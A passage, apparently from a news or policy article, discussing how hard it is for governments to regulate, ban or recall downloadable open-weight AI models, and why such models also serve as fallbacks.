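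Sobel's amendment could have reached some downloaded models through the data centres that ran them. But officials would first have had to identify those data centres, and the amendment would not have reached a model small enough to run on an office computer. According to Smith, the government's own amendment could apply to the developer of an open-weight model if an energy company built on that model. But inspecting or punishing the developer would not remove copies already downloaded.

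A government could also make it illegal to use a particular model. Hospitals, banks and power companies would probably obey, because they answer to regulators and insurers, but criminals would not. A ban would therefore remove most of the danger from a model that misread medical scans, but would do little about one that helped people attack water systems.

Downloadable models are hard to recall, which also makes them good fallbacks. No American company or agency could have switched off the one that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in. If governments start ordering companies to shut down hosted models, more organisations will have a reason to keep their own copy.
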